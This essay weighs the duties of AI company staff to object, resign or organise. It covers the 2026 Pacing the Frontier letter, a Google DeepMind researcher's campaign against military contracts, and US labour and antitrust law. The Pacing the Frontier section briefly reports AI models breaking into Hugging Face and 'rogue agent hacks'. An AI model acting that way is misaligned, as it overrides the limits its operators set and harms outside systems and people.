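Seniority strengthens both the duty to stay and argue and the duty to leave if arguing fails. A senior researcher can change more by staying, but she also contributes more to what the company does, lends it more respectability, knows more about its plans and usually has more savings. She can't easily justify staying and saying nothing. Sam, who has no savings and a three-month fellowship, can finish his term and choose his next employer more carefully, since his duty is mostly to avoid taking a worse job.

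### Deciding in advance

People who join a company with doubts often plan to leave if it gets worse. But it may get worse slowly, and each step will look small to someone who has got used to the one before, as happened at Morton Thiokol before the Challenger disaster. Writing down in advance what would make them leave can help, because they can then compare the company's conduct with what they used to find unacceptable.

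Saunders lists some warning signs: managers withhold important information from an employee or keep them away from power, nobody corrects bad decisions, and nobody can hold the leaders to account. He thinks the safest default in that situation is to leave. Carlsmith has promised to leave if his view of his impact, his freedom to speak or the risks changes enough. Both lists are sensible, but they rely heavily on the employee's own judgement, which may be getting worse, and an employee can always decide that their impact is still just large enough to justify staying.

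Ruth should set conditions that a friend could check. She might write that she will leave if the company again publishes a safety report that omits a failure she has documented, or if by 1 June nobody outside the launch team has the authority to delay a release. She should also write down what she expects to achieve by then, so that another year without results counts against staying. If she keeps choosing dates just after her next shares vest, she should suspect that the money is influencing her decision.

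Nobody seems to have tested whether such promises work at AI companies. Evidence from other habits suggests a modest effect. The economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only about one in nine accepted. A year after the offer, smokers who received it were about three percentage points more likely to pass a test than those who didn't. A private note is probably weaker, because breaking it carries no financial penalty. Giving copies to two friends makes it harder to ignore. Publishing it makes it harder still, but could reveal confidential plans or annoy the colleagues Ruth needs to persuade.

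Living below one's salary has a more predictable effect. If Karl takes home $350,000 a year and spends $300,000, he saves enough each year to live on for two months. If he spends $100,000, he saves enough for two and a half years. He can then resign, or risk dismissal by objecting, without first asking whether he can pay the mortgage. Saving won't stop him from wanting his colleagues' respect, and Inés can't save at all on an hourly wage.

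Friends outside the company help in ways that money doesn't. Ruth can't tell them about an unreleased model, but she can ask whether it sounds reasonable that she has postponed the same decision three times. It helps if at least one of them doesn't work in AI and wouldn't think less of her for resigning or for staying.

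## Does acting together lower the price for each person?

Ruth's friends can tell her whether her plans sound reasonable, but unlike her colleagues, they can't put pressure on her employer. Suppose she wants a rule that every safety report must list every failure the testers documented, so that nobody can leave one out again. If she asks alone, her managers may decide that she is the problem, but they can't easily sideline 40 people who ask together.

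### Why nobody wants to go first

Suppose objecting alone would do Ruth 100 units of harm, counting strain, lost promotions and the risk to her job, while objecting as one of at least 40 people would do her 5. She has to speak before she knows how many will join her. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the group will reach 40, her expected harm is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 100, or 81. If she thinks the chance is 90%, her expected harm is 14.5.

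The two cases differ only in what Ruth believes about her colleagues. If she would accept a loss of up to 30 units for the sake of the rule, she will speak only when she thinks the chance of enough support is at least about 74%. Her colleagues are making the same calculation about her. A hundred people who would each gladly accept a loss of 5 units could all stay silent because none of them knows that the others are willing too.

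With a conditional pledge, Ruth doesn't have to guess whether enough people will join her. She writes the request and asks an outside lawyer to keep the list of names. If 40 people sign by the end of the month, the lawyer sends the signed request to the executives. Otherwise, the lawyer destroys the list. The burden on Ruth of signing is then 5 units if enough people join and almost nothing if they don't.

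The example leaves out a good deal. Forty people bearing 5 units each bear 200 in total, twice what Ruth would have borne alone, so acting together here lowers the burden on each person but doubles the total. Somebody also has to write the request and approach the first few colleagues, and that person may bear far more than 5 units. The list could leak. Signing is also riskier for Inés, whose agency can decline to renew her contract, than for an engineer with $10 million in the bank.

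Acting together doesn't always protect people, either, because a company may easily be able to do without the whole group. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins at its offices against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google said they had disrupted work, while the organisers said that some of those dismissed had not taken part.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, staff of several rival companies published a joint statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It argued that this was needed because companies may be close to automating AI research, and each is under pressure not to slow down alone. Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134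 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

On the first day, 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta signed the open letter, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, as did Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, and Evan Hubinger, who stayed. A rough count relayed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi) put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. By 4 August the total had passed 1,300, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), a congressman's statement of support.

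Signing probably carried little risk for most of these people. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore weak evidence on whether acting together protects staff who oppose their employers, since few of the signatories were doing that. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names from the public list, which suggests that some expected trouble or wanted privacy.

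The letter did help people learn what others thought. In ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said it helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. An engineer who had worried in private could now see that hundreds of colleagues had signed.

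Those colleagues agreed on fairly little. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, while another OpenAI signatory was "not in favor of stopping". Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could cover anything from today's hacking incidents to the end of humanity. thezvi thought the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because it got more people to sign. But politicians can agree with such a letter without doing much.

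*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some in the industry credited the letter with that summer's training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. But the companies' own accidents were reason enough to pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted a slowdown that outsiders could predict and verify.

The government has not done what the letter asked. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and Congress remained divided. On 29 September, companies instead signed a voluntary White House accord. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the accord provides for internal controls, teams to check them, outside auditors and a board committee, but has no formal means of enforcement. David Robinson,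 formerly of OpenAI, called it "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

On 3 December the signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Staff can at least hold their employers to those dates.

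### Alex Turner's campaign

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent the first months of 2026 trying to organise colleagues against something their employer wanted to do. The following is his side of the story. He doesn't quote private conversations without permission, and he acknowledges that readers can't verify his descriptions of them.

In January, after Department of Homeland Security officers had killed at least two people, Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject. Turner doubted that Google would care if a hundred ordinary research engineers resigned, but thought it might care about ten people it couldn't replace, or even one. He had in mind Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models, who had publicly criticised the immigration authorities. Dean suggested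 that Turner email the chief executives of Google, DeepMind and Google Cloud. None replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch with him.

In late February, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner feared that Google would accept the terms Anthropic was refusing. At a conference in Paris, he asked the computer scientist Stuart Russell for help. Russell said on stage that his association for safe and ethical AI would probably poll its members about a statement. According to Turner, the poll never happened. The association told him, among other things, that there wasn't time before the deadline and that Anthropic had already stood firm.

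Inside DeepMind, Turner posted a message calling on Google to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He then wrote to them privately about a petition. This was a clever way around the problem of going first, because reacting with a heart carried little risk and showed him whom to ask. Within a day or two, about 250 people had signed the petition, which asked Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed the same limits. The petition opposed mass surveillance only of Americans, to improve its chances. Turner later regretted making that concession before negotiations had begun.

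In March he helped recruit signatories, including Dean, for a legal brief supporting Anthropic in court. The *New York Times* reported that the Google signatures added to some Pentagon officials' doubts about relying on the company, so the campaign may have delayed the deal.

Turner also took holiday to write a 25-page proposal. It would have required human control over the use of force and ruled out using AI to profile people not already under investigation. A panel of seven senior staff would have advised on contracts, with two seats for the cloud business and a ten-day limit on any delay. Several senior employees indicated they would take a stand if Dean did. Turner wanted the plan to depend on one person because a company could break up a larger group by offering a few members $15 million each to stay.

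At lunch on 17 March, Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the panel. Turner then sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. People who worked for those two seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months, and Turner never received one from the two themselves.

In late April, Turner and more than 600 other employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified AI work. Turner didn't think a complete refusal was the right limit, but preferred it to no limit. Google signed a classified deal anyway, allowing use for "any lawful government purpose". The contract said that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful government decisions. Turner considered the contract's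 restrictions unenforceable. He resigned without another job, and knew of only one other person who had left over the deal.

Google holds that selling access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms is a responsible way to support national security. Hassabis has said that the world has become more dangerous, that AI companies need to work with governments, and that benefits must still substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Google withdrew from a Pentagon contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review, which suggests its reviewers can sometimes stop a project. Turner infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to leave. Turner may be right, but Dean could have argued hard in private and lost.

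The campaign let almost everyone except Turner object with little personal sacrifice. He doesn't report that Google punished anyone for signing, but he spent his holidays and months of effort on the campaign and ended up without a job. He also gave 250 people a plan that relied so heavily on Dean that it could fail at a single lunch.

### What was different in 2018

Google's staff had won a similar fight eight years earlier. Google had a small contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In spring 2018, about 4,000 employees told Pichai in a signed letter that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building weapons. It then dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

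The Maven protest was part of a wider wave in which tech workers signed petitions and walked out over issues from censorship to sexual misconduct, as Fortune (2019) described. It was also much larger than Turner's, with 4,000 people, nearly 5% of the staff of Google's parent company at the time, compared with 600, well under 1%, in 2026. Google also gave up little money by dropping Maven, since the contract reportedly brought in about $9 million at first. By April 2026, the Pentagon had shown that it would punish a company for refusing its terms when it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Engineers were also less secure, because repeated layoffs and the automation of programming had changed the labour market, according to Tech Policy Press.

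But Google removed the weapons ban from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after the protest. No employee organisation had the power to hold the company to them, and a petition that wins a promise can't by itself stop a later executive from dropping it.

Staff have since tried other forms of joint action. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint open letter during the dispute over Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Several existing groups signed Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* as organizations, so none of their members had to sign individually.

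### Scott Alexander's case for organising

In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that worried staff who want to stay should organise, and that they would not need an officially recognised union. He thought skilled AI researchers were so scarce that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of the best threatened to walk out, even if the law did not require it. A group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already supports interested employees and is looking into other ways to organise.

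He suggested that such a group could resist unfair dismissals, demand to know how much computing power goes to safety, and hold companies to what they promised in September, for instance by setting a date for outside evaluators to start work. He thought it would be useful even at a company where staff trust the leaders. An executive's promise is more credible when staff would protest if the executive broke it.

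His most ambitious idea is for staff at rival companies to coordinate. If OpenAI's managers said they had to build a less monitorable kind of model because Anthropic would otherwise build it first, OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike to prevent that. If both groups refused to build it, neither company would have to worry about the other building it first.

### What American law allows

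Alexander is right that employees don't need a recognised union. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court held that a company broke the law by firing seven non-union workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop.

But he is too relaxed when he says two employees behind a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would be enough, because their activity also has to concern their interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the court extended protection to a newsletter about minimum-wage politics, but warned that some causes would be too remote from the job. Ruth and a colleague have a strong claim if they ask for more testers or for protection from retaliation, but a much weaker one if they ask the company to stop building superintelligence because it could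 kill everyone. Alexander largely accepts this and expects scarcity to protect them instead.

He also proposes that staff jointly refuse to work on a dangerous design. This is riskier than a full strike, because the law generally doesn't protect people who refuse some of their duties while being paid for the rest. A company may also hire permanent replacements during an ordinary strike over working conditions. The strikers keep a right to be recalled when suitable jobs open up, though Alexander thinks the company can dismiss them once they are replaced.

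Supervisors have no such protection. The Act excludes anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct other staff, and the courts also exclude managers who make policy. Ruth is probably covered, but Leila probably isn't, because she leads the safety team and assigns its testers, though her signature would carry more weight. The company can't solve this by setting up a "research council" itself, because the Act forbids employers to dominate or finance a labour organisation. DeepMind's staff in London come under British law, which lets them strike after a formal ballot, but only if the dispute is mainly about work matters such as pay, conditions or the allocation of duties.

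Even a good case can take years, and the usual remedy is reinstatement with back pay, so it will not help Ruth pay next month's mortgage.

Competition law is a harder problem, because antitrust rules might prevent the companies from agreeing to pause, as Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Workers have more freedom, as Alexander says. American law has partly exempted unions from antitrust rules since 1914. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court read the exemption broadly, provided a union acts in its own interest and doesn't combine with outsiders such as employers. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the court held that a union can lose the exemption if it agrees with some employers to impose terms on other employers.

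Employees at two companies could probably legally agree to demand the same staffing for safety tests. An agreement to stop a whole line of research would be legally untested, especially if executives had quietly encouraged it. Alexander acknowledges that his example may be barely legal, but expects any penalty to be weak. That seems optimistic, because a successful private antitrust claim brings triple damages. Anyone planning such an agreement would need legal advice before contacting employees at a rival company.

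### Objections to organising

Many staff don't share Ruth's worries, and an organisation can't honestly speak for people who disagree with it. In an online discussion before the 2026 letter, a DeepMind safety researcher doubted that even 50 of the thousands of people at the labs would publicly ask for everyone to shut down. More than 1,100 signed the letter because it asked for much less. An employee group could also focus on demands that people with different fears can share. For example, someone who thinks extinction is science fiction may still want safety reports to be complete.

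A group of researchers might also pursue its own interests at the public's expense. Alexander suggests starting with the fear that AI will automate researchers' jobs, since this would attract colleagues who don't worry about safety. That could work, but the same group might later oppose the automatic log checker that Ruth needs. Members can reduce the danger by publishing what they ask for and why.

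A more serious problem is that some employees are more valuable than others. If a dozen stars hold most of the bargaining power, the group may neglect Inés, and Karl's signature may seem pointless. But Karl matters more in a group than he does alone, because it is harder to replace 60 engineers at once than to replace one. One resignation from his team of 300 would delay the model by about eight hours, so 60 separate resignations, each followed by a quick replacement, would delay it by about 20 days. If all 60 left together and their posts stayed empty for a year on average, the delay would be about two and a half months.

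Employees may lose leverage as AI improves, because a strike achieves less if models can keep doing the work. The companies say they may be close to automating AI research, so Alexander wants employees to act soon. This is a good reason to use their leverage now to secure arrangements that don't depend on it later, such as a contract that lets outside auditors publish what they find. A right to strike over each release would be much less effective in a company that needs only a tenth of its engineers.

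### Who can be asked to sign?

Organising is still risky and may not change a company. Google's staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026, and the largest letter asked for something most signatories' employers already supported. But a duty to join can be reasonable even when success is unlikely, if joining requires little sacrifice.

Most staff at frontier companies, including capabilities staff, can fairly be expected to spend an hour on a serious request from colleagues, and to sign it if they agree with it and the risk is small. This is no more than a fair share in Murphy's sense, and far less demanding than resigning or going to the press. If they disagree, they need only give an honest answer. Karl has a particularly good reason to take part, because he helps build what Ruth is worried about and because safety staff are too few to reach most thresholds without people like him.

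The duty to sign comes from what researchers and engineers owe the public and one another, so an employer has no right to demand a signature, even on a letter it supports. The duty is also weaker for anyone who would lose much more than 5 units by signing. A colleague whose visa depends on the job, or Inés near the end of her contract, may reasonably wait until many others have signed, sign without having their name published, or not sign at all. Colleagues can ask more than a signature of someone with Jeff Dean's standing, since the company would listen to him and he could easily find other work.

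Organising is much more demanding than signing because it can take over a person's life. Nobody could have required Turner to spend his holidays drafting contract terms. A group can make the job less demanding by sharing the drafting and changing organisers every few months, and people who benefit from the work should expect to take a turn at some of it. Striking is also much more demanding than signing, so it needs a correspondingly better reason and a realistic chance of success.

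If Ruth's list has only 38 names at the end of the month, the lawyer will destroy it and each signatory will have lost about an hour. But any two colleagues who agreed with her and could safely have signed, but didn't bother, will have kept those 38 people from being heard.
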